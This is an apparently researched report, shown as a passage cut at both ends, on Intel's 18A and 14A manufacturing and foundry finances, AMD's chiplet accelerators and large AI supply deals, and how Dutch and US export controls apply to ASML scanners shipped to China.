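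Hsiao (2026) reported in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that 18A costs were falling, with the savings reaching different Intel products and the foundry business at different speeds. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, had warned in October 2025 that 18A yields were good enough to supply customers but not to earn normal margins, and that they might not reach the industry's usual level until 2027.

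### High-NA EUV in production

Intel was the first company to sell high-volume logic chips made with High-NA EUV. *Intel starts using ASML's High NA EUV technology to produce chips* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Intel installed its first High-NA machine in Hillsboro, Oregon, in 2024 and finished acceptance tests on a more capable one in December 2025. ASML announced in July 2026 that Intel was using High-NA for some layers of some Core Ultra Series 3 laptop processors, code-named Panther Lake. Intel confirmed that laptops containing these chips were on their way to customers (Cutress, 2026, *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*).

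Intel limited the risk by qualifying the same layers for both High-NA and ordinary EUV, so it can make the processors with either. Cutress reported that yields were about the same with both, so High-NA can work in a factory. But equal yields do not show that it saves money, since Cutress put the price of a High-NA machine at $380 million.

In September, Intel and ASML reported that more than a million wafers had gone through High-NA machines at Intel. The count includes wafers used for testing and certifying the machines, for research and development, and for producing Panther Lake layers, according to Evertiq's *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone* (2026). Intel has not said how many wafers went to each use, so the figure does not show how many chips for sale it has made with High-NA. The total is also smaller than it sounds, since a single machine running without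 pause at its rated 175 wafers an hour would reach a million in about eight months.

The pace of High-NA wafer processing has nevertheless risen sharply. Amir (2026), in *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*, put Intel's share at about three quarters of all High-NA wafers to date, which implies a worldwide total of about 1.3 million. ASML's figure for the end of 2025 was just over 400,000. If the companies count in the same way, High-NA machines processed about twice as many wafers in the first eight months of 2026 as in all previous years.

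Laptop dies fit easily into High-NA's smaller exposure area, but the largest accelerator dies don't fit. Intel has developed design rules for stitching, which joins two exposures on one die. It has also spent more than three years trying to persuade the industry to adopt masks twice the usual size, which would make stitching unnecessary. Mask makers would need new equipment to produce these masks, so stitching is likely to be used sooner.

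### From a warning to a commitment on 14A

Intel's next process after 18A is 14A, which uses second-generation gate-all-around transistors and connects them more directly to the power wires on the back of the chip. Intel designed it for High-NA EUV from the start, with ordinary EUV as a fallback for some layers.

In July 2025, Intel warned investors that it might abandon 14A if it could not win a significant outside customer and meet that customer's milestones, and that it might then stop developing leading-edge processes altogether. Tan told employees that there would be "no more blank checks" and that Intel would add 14A capacity only when customers had committed to use it. Making 14A depend on customers protected shareholders from the cost of an empty fab, but it also gave customers a reason to wait. A chip designer spends years and often hundreds of millions of dollars on a design for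 one process, and would lose much of that if Intel cancelled the process.

A year later Intel made the commitment. *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) reported that volume production would begin in 2028. Intel plans "risk production" of its own products in the second half of 2027, making small batches to prove the process works. In October 2026 it released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, which contains the rules and models that chip designers need and is close to final.

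Blackwood found no new high-volume outside customer for 14A in the October results, and in July Intel still listed the search for large customers among its risks. Intel probably felt able to commit to 14A anyway because demand for its CPUs exceeded supply, so it could expect to fill more of a 14A fab with its own products, and because it had raised money by selling new shares in August. Martin reports that the sale raised $20 billion and Blackwood $23 billion. The higher figure probably includes shares sold under an option that let the banks sell 15% more.

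In August 2026 Zinsner also said that defects on 14A were falling faster than on any Intel process since 22 nm, which entered production in 2011. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* that better inspection has changed what Intel counts as a defect, and that 14A could improve as fast as 22 nm did without having a similar defect density. Intel's 10 nm process also looked promising two years before production, and it still arrived late.

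### Who has agreed to use Intel's fabs

Tan announced on 18 November 2026 that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A, but did not name it. Intel's technology chief, Pushkar Ranade, later said the customer would use 18A-P, an improved version that had entered risk production in June. Intel has not disclosed how many wafers the customer ordered or when production will start. Press reports have linked Apple to 18A-P, but neither company has confirmed a deal, according to Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*.

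It is unclear why the new customer counts as the "first". Microsoft and Amazon each announced in 2024 that they would have a chip made on 18A, and the Japanese chip designer Socionext said in August 2026 that it would develop chips on 18A-P. Stan noted that Intel had not explained how the new customer differed from Socionext. The earlier companies may have agreed to design chips but not yet ordered them in volume. If so, an announcement that a company has chosen an Intel process is weak evidence that it will buy many wafers.

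Intel has had clearer success with packaging. On the day of Tan's announcement, Microsoft became the first company to announce that it would use Intel's EMIB technology for chips it designs for its Azure data centres. *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026) reported that this was separate from the 18A-P contract. EMIB connects dies through small pieces of silicon set into the circuit board, so it does not need the separate base layer that TSMC's CoWoS puts between the dies and the board. A customer can send TSMC-made dies to Intel for packaging, so it can try Intel as a supplier without redesigning its chip for an Intel process. Intel also has a confirmed agreement with the security company Fortinet to develop and manufacture a processor for its network equipment.

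### The government's shareholding

Intel was the largest recipient under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking in the United States. In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded the company up to $7.86 billion for fabs and packaging plants in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. The department was to pay in stages as Intel met construction and production targets. A separate programme, Secure Enclave, offered Intel about $3.2 billion to make military chips.

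Intel had received $2.2 billion when the Trump administration changed the terms in August 2025. The government agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion of the main award and the $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, and in return it would receive shares:

- It bought 433.3 million shares, or about 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. The market price was $24.80.
- It has no seat on the board, and it must vote with the board on most matters.
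- It can buy a further 5% at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel ceases to own at least 51% of its foundry business.
- Intel no longer has to share profits with the government or repay the main award if it misses the original targets.

About 159 million of the shares went into escrow, and Intel releases them to the Commerce Department as it receives the Secure Enclave money. Intel records the escrowed shares as a liability that grows with the share price. In the second quarter of 2026, the increase in that liability caused a paper loss of $12.5 billion, which turned an otherwise profitable quarter into a net loss of $11.0 billion. The paper loss implies that the share price rose by almost $80 in three months, which would have added more than $30 billion to the value of the government's whole stake.

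Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that taxpayers should get something back for money the previous administration had given away. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a similar condition in 2022, agreed. Financially, they have been right so far. Supporters also argued that the United States could not let its only home-grown maker of leading-edge logic chips fail, and that the government's backing would reassure customers and investors. SoftBank agreed to invest $2 billion in Intel that August, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in September, although Nvidia did not commit to using Intel's fabs. In a statement reproduced by Hartware, Zinsner said these investments and the government's accelerated funding had strengthened Intel's balance sheet.

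Opponents included Senator Rand Paul, who called government ownership a step towards socialism. Another objection is that the government gave up its leverage. Under the original award it could withhold money if Intel did not build the fabs, but it now owns shares that can rise in value even if Intel builds nothing in Ohio. A third objection is that the Commerce Department, which holds the shares, also decides whether Intel's rivals Nvidia and AMD may sell their accelerators in China. It keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders would find it hard to tell if the shareholding had influenced a decision. Intel, which earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned investors that foreign governments might treat it differently because of the shareholding.

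### Where Intel is building

Intel makes 18A wafers at Fab 52 in Chandler, Arizona, which became fully operational in October 2025. Fab 62, a second new fab next to it, is unfinished. Intel develops new processes in Oregon.

Intel announced two fabs in Ohio in 2022 and planned to start production in 2025. It has postponed them several times. In February 2025 it moved the start of production at the first fab to 2030 or 2031, and it slowed construction again that July. A federal tax credit covers 35% of the cost of a fab, but only if construction begins by the end of 2026, so Intel has had to decide quickly on any further projects.

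The Irish plant, in Leixlip, makes server processors on Intel 3, the process before 18A. In July 2026 Intel announced a €5 billion expansion of Intel 3 production. Intel did not name the site in its release, but the currency and the process suggest it is in Ireland.

In July 2025, Intel cancelled its planned fabs in Magdeburg, Germany, and a packaging plant in Poland. The German project would have cost about €30 billion, of which the German government had agreed to pay almost €10 billion. Tan said that Intel had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) points out that within a year Intel had too little capacity. The Magdeburg fabs would not have eased the shortage, since they could not have opened before the late 2020s.

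Tan blamed three problems for the shortage in October 2026. Yields and production times on Intel 3 were still not good enough, the circuit boards needed for EMIB were scarce throughout the industry, and an explosion had killed two workers and shut a fab in Israel that makes older server processors. The first two also affect Intel's prospects as a foundry, because outside customers need the same boards and will compete with Intel's own products for space in its fabs.

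### Intel and TSMC compared

| | Intel's foundry business | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to outside customers, second quarter of 2026 | About $0.3 billion | About $39 billion |
| Operating result, 2025 | Loss of about $10 billion | Profit of about $62 billion |
| Customers | Intel and a few others | More than 500 companies |

The $0.3 billion of outside sales is the $5.8 billion that the foundry business reported minus $5.5 billion of sales to Intel's own divisions. It includes sales to Altera, which became an outside customer only when Intel gave up control of it. The foundry business lost $2.1 billion in that quarter, down from $3.2 billion a year earlier, and $1.9 billion in the next quarter. Intel's product divisions pay the foundry roughly what an outside supplier would charge, so the losses arise at least partly because the fabs still cost too much to run, even when they make Intel's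 own chips, and not only because Intel is spending money to find customers.

Intel also has far less capacity than TSMC. It designed Fab 52 for roughly 10,000 wafers a week, or about half a million a year. TSMC's fabs can process about 17 million a year, although many of those are for older chips. TSMC spent $40.9 billion on fabs and equipment in 2025, while Intel spent $7.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Intel will not match TSMC's scale this decade, although its technology can match TSMC's in some respects.

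### What a successful Intel would change

Intel could be useful to buyers of AI chips without matching TSMC's scale. If it could make large accelerators with a good yield, Nvidia, AMD and Google would have an alternative when TSMC's lines were full and could bargain for lower prices. Some production would also continue if an earthquake or a Chinese blockade stopped Taiwan's fabs, though TSMC's plants in Arizona offer some of this protection.

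Intel could help soonest with packaging, because it can package accelerators whose dies come from TSMC. Making the dies itself will take longer. A company that began designing an accelerator for Intel's 14A process now would be unlikely to have it in volume before late 2028, and most companies would want to see the process work on Intel's own products first.

Making accelerators at Intel would change where chips come from more than it would change the total supply of compute. Intel buys its EUV machines from ASML, whose planned output for 2027 is nearly sold out, and accelerators from its fabs would need HBM from the same three memory makers. While EUV machines and HBM are scarce, every machine Intel gets is one that TSMC, Samsung or a memory maker cannot have.

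## What does AMD design, and who makes its chips?

AMD designs processors, graphics chips and Instinct accelerators, and TSMC makes its most advanced dies. By late 2026 AMD had agreed to supply three AI companies with accelerators that will draw up to 14 gigawatts of power, but it had only begun to deliver them.

### How AMD gave up its fabs

For its first four decades AMD, like Intel, made processors in its own fabs. It sold far fewer chips than Intel, so each new manufacturing process cost it more per chip. In 2006 it also borrowed heavily to buy the graphics company ATI for $5.4 billion, and by 2008 it was making large losses.

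In March 2009 AMD moved its fabs into a new company, GlobalFoundries, which it owned jointly with an Abu Dhabi government investment fund. The fund paid AMD $700 million and put $1.4 billion into GlobalFoundries, which also took over more than $1 billion of AMD's debt. AMD gave up its last shares in the company in 2012.

After the split, AMD was still committed to buying wafers from GlobalFoundries. In 2012 it agreed to pay $320 million to get out of an order for wafers it no longer needed, and in 2016 it agreed to pay $100 million for more freedom to use other foundries. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process because of the cost. AMD moved its 7 nm processors to TSMC, which was already making AMD's first 7 nm graphics chip.

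The timing was good because TSMC was making 7 nm chips in volume while Intel was still struggling with 10 nm. In slides from July 2026, AMD (2026) put its share of server CPU revenue at 46%, up from almost nothing in 2017. AMD had its first product silicon from TSMC's 2 nm process in 2025.

### Chiplets and yield

AMD builds its larger products from chiplets, small dies that work together in one package. Its first such server processor, released in 2017, had four dies of about 2.1 square centimetres each. AMD's engineers later estimated that the four dies used 10% more silicon than a single large die would have, but cost about 40% less.

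The simple yield model, *e*^(−*DA*), explains most of the saving. Suppose a processor needs 8 square centimetres of circuits (*A*) and the fab has 0.1 defects per square centimetre (*D*). Splitting the processor into four chiplets adds about 10% to this area for the circuits that connect them.

| | One large die | Four chiplets |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 8 cm² | 2.2 cm² |
| Yield of each die | 45% | 80% |
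| Silicon used per working processor | 17.8 cm² | 11.0 cm² |

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres. If we ignore the waste at its edge, it yields about 40 working processors made with large dies, or 64 made with chiplets.

The saving depends on testing the chiplets before joining them. If AMD assembled four untested chiplets, all four would work only 41% of the time (0.80⁴), slightly less often than the single large die. When AMD tests them first, a defect wastes 2.2 square centimetres of silicon instead of 8.

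Chiplets help most when a process is new and defects are common. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the large die would use 88 square centimetres of silicon per working processor, while the chiplets would use only 17. Spare circuits narrow the gap, but chiplets still make it less risky to put a large accelerator on a new node. They also let AMD use an expensive node only for the parts that benefit from it, and an older one for the rest.

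The disadvantage is that the package becomes harder to build. The MI455X, AMD's newest accelerator, joins 12 chiplets and 12 stacks of HBM. If each of the 24 parts attaches correctly 99% of the time, only 79% of packages work (0.99²⁴). At 99.9%, 98% work. A failed package can waste good dies and expensive memory, so AMD depends on very reliable packaging.

### The MI455X and the Helios rack

AMD began shipping the MI455X, an accelerator in its MI450 series, in volume in the third quarter of 2026. It has 320 billion transistors on a mix of 2 nm and 3 nm dies. AMD (2025) calls the packaging "3.5D" because it stacks some dies and places others side by side. The accelerator has 432 GB of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, and can read it at 23.3 terabytes a second.

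AMD sells the MI455X mainly as part of Helios, a rack that works as one large computer. Each rack holds 72 MI455X accelerators and 18 of AMD's "Venice" server CPUs, according to 杨 (2026), in *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*. AMD does not build the racks in its own factories. In 2025 it bought ZT Systems, a maker of data centre equipment, kept the engineers who designed racks and agreed to sell the manufacturing business to Sanmina. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro also sell Helios systems.

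The July slides compare Helios with Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, which also has 72 accelerators. An exaflop here is a billion billion operations a second.

| | Helios | AMD's stated lead over Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers | 2.9 exaflops | 15% |
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers | 1.4 exaflops | 15% |
| HBM capacity | 31 TB | 50% |
| HBM bandwidth | 1.7 PB/s | 6% |
| Bandwidth between accelerators in the rack | 260 TB/s | None |
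| Bandwidth to other racks | 43 TB/s | 50% |

Helios's lead in memory capacity is real and useful, because a rack with more memory can hold a larger model or serve more users at once. Its lead in speed is doubtful. A 15% lead implies about 2.5 exaflops for Vera Rubin, which is Nvidia's 4-bit figure for training. Nvidia's figure for inference (running finished models) is 3.6 exaflops, which would make Vera Rubin about a quarter faster than Helios.

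Peak speeds are also a poor guide to the performance customers get. AMD rates the MI455X at 40 petaflops (0.04 exaflops) with 4-bit numbers, but another of its slides gives a measured speed of 20 petaflops. In AMD's tests of working models, Helios produced 10% to 15% more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per accelerator than Vera Rubin. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) puts the advantage at up to 30% more tokens per dollar, which suggests AMD also assumed a lower cost for Helios. AMD chose the models and settings for these tests, so a buyer with other workloads could easily find Vera Rubin ahead.

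### Software

Nvidia's greatest advantage over AMD has been CUDA, the software that programmers have used since 2007 to run general-purpose calculations on Nvidia's GPUs. Many AI programs rely on routines that engineers tuned by hand for Nvidia's chips. AMD's open-source equivalent, ROCm, long had a reputation for missing features and crashes.

ROCm has improved. AMD reports that more than three million models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, run on its hardware without changes. It also reports that one round of updates made inference 3.3 times as fast on average across three models, and training 2.4 times as fast across three others. Gains that large on the same hardware mean the earlier software left most of the chip's speed unused. Support for the MI455X was still incomplete at its launch in July, when an engineering director at Meta said only that full support in PyTorch,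 the most widely used AI framework, was "on track". ROCm 10, released in the third quarter, starts large clusters faster and helps long jobs continue after faults.

Coding agents may weaken Nvidia's advantage here, because they can now do much of the work of moving a program to another chip. AMD told investors in November that one Anthropic engineer had used Claude to get Anthropic's latest model running well on AMD's previous accelerator in a weekend, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会：数据中心营收近乎翻倍 明年收入占比将破80%* (2026). This is a single example from a company promoting its own chips, and Anthropic has unusually good engineers. But the largest AI companies, which buy the most accelerators, can all do the same.

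### The large supply agreements

Buyers now describe large orders by the electric power the equipment will draw. If each accelerator uses 3 kilowatts, including its share of the CPUs, networking and cooling, one gigawatt runs about 330,000 of them, or 4,600 Helios racks. AMD has three agreements on that scale:

| Customer | Announced | Size | Planned start | Shares or investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
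| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW | Second half of 2026 | OpenAI can receive up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 GW | Second half of 2026 | Meta can receive up to 160 million AMD shares; AMD invests $1 billion in Meta |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | First half of 2027 | AMD invests up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

The OpenAI terms come from the release reprinted by Wccftech. AMD is also making a custom version of the MI450 for Meta (AMD, 2026). It will supply Anthropic with standard Helios racks, and only the first gigawatt has a starting date (AMD, 2026). Oracle said in October 2025 that it would initially install 50,000 MI450 accelerators, or about 0.15 gigawatts by the same estimate. Microsoft agreed to use Helios in its Azure cloud shortly before the Anthropic deal (Constellation Research, *Anthropic to deploy AMD Helios in strategic pact*, 2026).

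OpenAI and Meta hold warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a set price. OpenAI would pay one cent a share, and it earns the shares in stages as it buys more accelerators and as AMD's share price reaches targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt of accelerators. Meta's warrants also depend on performance, according to Rallies' *AMD Partners with Meta on 6GW GPU Deployment, Issues 160M-Share Warrants*. Together, the two companies' warrants equal about a fifth of AMD's existing shares.

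The warrants are in effect a discount that AMD's shareholders pay for. They give OpenAI and Meta a reason to make AMD's hardware work, and AMD gives up the shares only if the orders come through and its share price rises enough. But a company that receives shares worth billions for buying accelerators may buy more than it would at full price, so the size of the orders may overstate how much customers value the product. In the Anthropic deal, the investment goes from AMD to the customer, "in the opposite direction", as Tom's Hardware put it in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. Anthropic could spend that money on AMD's chips, which would make AMD's sales look stronger than outside demand alone would.

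Deliveries were still small at the end of October, though Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle all had their first Helios racks running. *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026) reports that Meta was still testing its racks, and *AMD Says Meta Is Testing Helios Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that AMD gave neither the number of systems nor a date for wider use. AMD expected deliveries to rise sharply in the fourth quarter. It plans roughly 3 gigawatts of deployments in 2027, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). At that pace, the three agreements would take nearly five years to complete.

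### Results for the third quarter of 2026

AMD's revenue was $13.4 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than a year earlier. Blackwood (2026), in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*, gives these figures from AMD's statement:

- Data centre revenue rose 97% to $8.5 billion, and the division's operating profit rose from $1.1 billion to $2.9 billion.
- PC processors brought in $2.9 billion, up 7%, and gaming chips $0.8 billion.
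- Net income was $2.4 billion, after a charge of $1.1 billion because the customers' warrants had become more valuable.

AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. Intel expected $15 billion to $16 billion, so AMD will outsell Intel for the first time if it meets its forecast (Dina, 2026, *AMD earnings*).

AMD's accelerators probably brought in less than $4.3 billion in the third quarter, since the company expected its AI revenue to overtake its server CPU revenue only in the fourth. AMD has said that a gigawatt is worth more than $10 billion in revenue, so it probably sold less than half a gigawatt of accelerators in the quarter, including older models. China adds little to these sales. The MI308, a weaker accelerator for that market, earned AMD about $390 million in the last quarter of 2025.

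### What limits AMD's output

AMD told investors in November that demand exceeded supply. It was working with suppliers to get more wafers, HBM, packaging and substrates (the small circuit boards under the chips). Nvidia needs all four too, but the two companies compete more for some than for others.

AMD and Nvidia compete least for wafers. TSMC makes the arithmetic dies of AMD's MI455X on its 2 nm lines, while Nvidia's Rubin accelerators use 3 nm. AMD has to outbid phone makers such as Apple for 2 nm wafers, and then divide what it gets between accelerators and its own Venice CPUs. It competes directly with Nvidia only for the 3 nm wafers used in the rest of the MI455X.

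Packaging is harder to get. AMD and Nvidia both depend on TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's CoWoS wafers in 2026 and AMD about 11%.

HBM may be the tightest limit because AMD uses so much of it. Each MI455X needs 12 stacks, compared with eight for Nvidia's Rubin. At an estimated 330,000 accelerators per gigawatt, AMD's plans for 2027 require about 12 million stacks.

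AMD secures supply partly by paying for it early. Its inventory reached $11.5 billion by the end of the third quarter, mostly in preparation for data centre orders, and its free cash flow fell by almost two thirds. Its long-term agreements with OpenAI and Meta also help, since a supplier is more willing to expand for a customer whose sales look certain. In November AMD said it had obtained more supply over the previous three months, and it raised its forecast for revenue growth in 2027 to more than 80%.

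### Does a second supplier add to total compute?

While factories are full, AMD mostly uses capacity that Nvidia or Google would otherwise use. It could also reduce the world's total peak compute. By AMD's comparison, its Helios system has 50% more HBM than Nvidia's Vera Rubin but only 15% more peak speed, so it has about 23% less peak speed per gigabyte (1.15 / 1.5 ≈ 0.77). If HBM were the only scarce input, every stack that went to AMD instead of Nvidia would lower that total. The loss in useful work would be smaller, because large models often need more memory more than they need more speed.

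If 3 nm wafers are the scarcest input, however, AMD's 2 nm dies add compute that Nvidia could not have made without redesigning its chips. Some of the wafers may also come from products with falling demand. AMD expects PC shipments to fall by at least 10% in 2027, which should free capacity at TSMC for servers and accelerators.

Over several years, competition can increase the available compute in other ways. It pushes down Nvidia's prices, so buyers with a fixed budget can afford more accelerators once supply catches up. They also have an alternative if one company's new product is late or faulty. AMD's orders encourage TSMC and the memory makers to expand, although Nvidia's demand alone would probably have justified most of that expansion.

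A second designer still adds less to the supply of AI chips than a second manufacturer would. If Intel or Samsung made some of AMD's dies, or if Intel packaged dies from TSMC, AMD could draw on capacity that the accelerator industry has barely used so far. Chiplets make this easier because AMD could move one small die to another foundry and leave the rest at TSMC, though it would still need the same HBM.

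## How do export controls reach a machine built in the Netherlands?

ASML needs a Dutch licence to send its more advanced scanners to China. It may also need an American one, because the United States applies its export rules to some foreign goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology. These rules now cover almost every advanced chipmaking machine in the world, but they exempt most shipments from the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries. As of December 2026, the Dutch government therefore usually decides whether a Chinese fab gets one of these scanners.

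### The Dutch licence

The EU's common list of controlled goods is part of its Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. Most entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on what to control. The list includes scanners that use light with a wavelength below 193 nm, so it has long covered EUV. Immersion scanners use light of exactly 193 nm, and the list covered those only if they could print features of 45 nm or less. It calculated this with the usual resolution formula and a fixed *k*₁ of 0.35:

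0.35 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

By this measure, immersion scanners were too coarse to fall under the controls, although fabs were already using them to print lines of about 40 nm. Wassenaar's members, which include Russia, decide unanimously, so they were unlikely to agree on a correction after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Governments wrote their own control lists without waiting for agreement under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Article 9 of the EU regulation lets a member state require licences for extra goods on grounds of public security, and the Netherlands did this for immersion scanners in 2023. In November 2025 the EU also added more chipmaking equipment to its common list.

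The Dutch minister considers who is buying the machine, what they will use it for and whether it might end up elsewhere. The minister can also require a licence for an unlisted machine if it may serve a military purpose in a country under an arms embargo. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989.

### How American rules reach foreign goods

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) always apply to goods that are in the United States or were made there, including spare parts from ASML's plants in Connecticut and California. They can also apply to goods made abroad if those goods contain American parts or were made using American technology.

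A foreign product falls under the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, known as the de minimis threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets this threshold at 25% for most countries, including China, and at 10% for a few others, such as Iran. The share includes only parts that would need a licence for that destination. If a scanner sells for €60 million and contains €9 million of such parts, the share is 15%, so the scanner stays outside the EAR where the 25% threshold applies.

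For some machines the threshold is zero, so any controlled American content brings them under US export rules. These include certain immersion scanners shipped to fabs that make advanced logic chips, unless the exporting country controls the same scanners itself. Since December 2024, the threshold has also been zero for many advanced machines that contain an American chip.

The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology or software. There are several versions for different products and buyers. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two versions for chipmaking machines in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). These also cover a machine that contains a chip from such a plant.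 Nearly all fabs use American equipment, so BIS tells exporters to presume that any listed machine that contains at least one chip, as every modern scanner does, qualifies.

Once the EAR apply to a machine, the exporter has to check who is buying it. The Entity List names organisations that can receive goods under the EAR only with a licence. Some entries carry a footnote that extends American jurisdiction. Footnote 5, for example, marks companies that BIS links to advanced chip production, and it triggers one of the two direct product rules for machines.

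The EAR also restricts items based on how they will be used. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send anything under the EAR to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, even if the fab isn't on any list. Logic chips count as advanced if they are made at 16/14 nm or below, or with fin-shaped or gate-all-around transistors, and flash memory does if it has 128 layers or more.

BIS first defined advanced DRAM by a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. In December 2024 it changed the definition to a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. A standard DRAM cell takes up about six squares, each one half-pitch wide, so at 18 nm its area is 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres. The new limit is about the same as the old one for ordinary designs, but it also covers manufacturers that use a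 more compact cell or stack their memory, as in HBM.

Finally, the EAR restrict what Americans may do, even with goods otherwise outside American jurisdiction. An American engineer may need a licence to install or repair a foreign machine in an advanced Chinese fab. When this rule appeared in October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A year later BIS exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects Americans who work for Chinese firms.

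### One order, tested against each rule

Suppose a Chinese fab making 7 nm logic chips orders an NXT:1980i, an immersion scanner from the mid-2010s, which ASML would ship from its factory in Veldhoven. The fab is on the Entity List with a Footnote 5 designation. Controlled American parts make up 15% of the scanner's value.

| Rule | How it applies | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch national list | It has included this model since September 2024 | Yes, from The Hague |
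| 25% content threshold | The American share is only 15% | No |
| Zero threshold for immersion scanners | It lapses because the Netherlands controls this model | No |
| Footnote 5 rules | They cover the scanner because it contains chips, but exempt exports from the Netherlands | No |
| Rule on advanced fabs | It leaves out Footnote 5 companies, which have their own licence rules | No |
| Rule on American staff | It exempts employees of Dutch companies | No |

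ASML therefore needs a Dutch licence but not an American one. The Dutch government would probably refuse, because it wants to keep these scanners from buyers like a 7 nm fab. It would be more likely to approve a sale to a fab making 40 nm chips for cars.

Small changes in the facts can bring American law back in:

- If ASML shipped the same scanner to this fab from a warehouse in Singapore, it would need an American licence, because the exemption depends on where the shipment starts as well as on who sends it.
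- If another Chinese fab already owned the scanner and sold it to this one, the seller would need an American licence. Moving a machine from a Chinese warehouse to the fab that originally ordered it does not count as a new transfer.
- If ASML sent this fab a replacement part from California, the part would need an American licence, because it is an American export.
- If Huawei were involved in the purchase, the exemption might not help. Huawei has a different footnote on the Entity List, Footnote 1, with its own direct product rule. A guide to the rules by the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) lists this among the rules that do not exempt shipments from Japan, and it does not exempt Dutch ones either.

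### The EUV licence and the first American rules

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. According to press reports in January 2020, American officials looked for a way to block the sale, but an audit found that the machine's American content was below 25%, so they tried to persuade the Dutch government to block it instead. The licence expired in mid-2019 before ASML had shipped the machine, and the government did not renew it. Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government* reports that the Dutch government has never let ASML ship its EUV machines to Chinese customers.

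American officials are not sure that this has kept EUV machines out of China. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that the US government believed one could be operating there, which ASML denied (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

The US rules of October 2022 introduced the controls on advanced fabs and American staff. They also added some chipmaking machines, mainly deposition tools, to the US control list, but no scanners. American suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research immediately lost sales to advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell most of their machines. The United States therefore pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls, and both agreed in January 2023.

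### Japan and the Netherlands follow in 2023

Japan acted first, adding 23 types of equipment to its control list on 23 July 2023. These include immersion scanners, which Nikon makes, and machines for cleaning, deposition and etching. The list names no target country. Exporters need a licence for every destination, but the trade ministry, METI, offers simpler procedures for 42 countries and regions, which do not include China.

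The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September 2023. They required ASML to get a licence for every shipment of the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). The rules also covered some deposition machines, which matter more to another Dutch company, ASM International. The government granted some licences for the rest of 2023, then partly revoked one shortly before the end of the year. The licence covered the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, and its partial revocation affected a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

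### Why overlay became the dividing line

The United States added immersion scanners to its own control list in October 2023 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The rule kept the 45 nm limit but lowered *k*₁ in the formula from 0.35 to 0.25. This gave an immersion scanner a value of 36 nm (0.25 × 193 / 1.35), which brought it under control. A dry DUV scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.93 had a value of 52 nm and remained uncontrolled.

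All modern immersion scanners have the same wavelength and numerical aperture, so this formula gives the same result for a new model as for an old one. BIS therefore added a limit on overlay, which is how accurately a scanner places one pattern on top of another. Overlay matters most in multi-patterning, so it largely determines how advanced a chip an immersion scanner can make.

The American rule divided scanners by overlay. Those with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, such as the NXT:2000i at 1.4 nm, needed a licence for any buyer in China. Those between 1.50 and 2.40 nm, such as the NXT:1980i at 1.6 nm, fell under the zero threshold if they were going to an advanced logic fab. At the time the Netherlands did not control the NXT:1980i, so ASML had to ask the US government for permission to send a Dutch-built scanner to such a fab.

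### The Hague takes back two models

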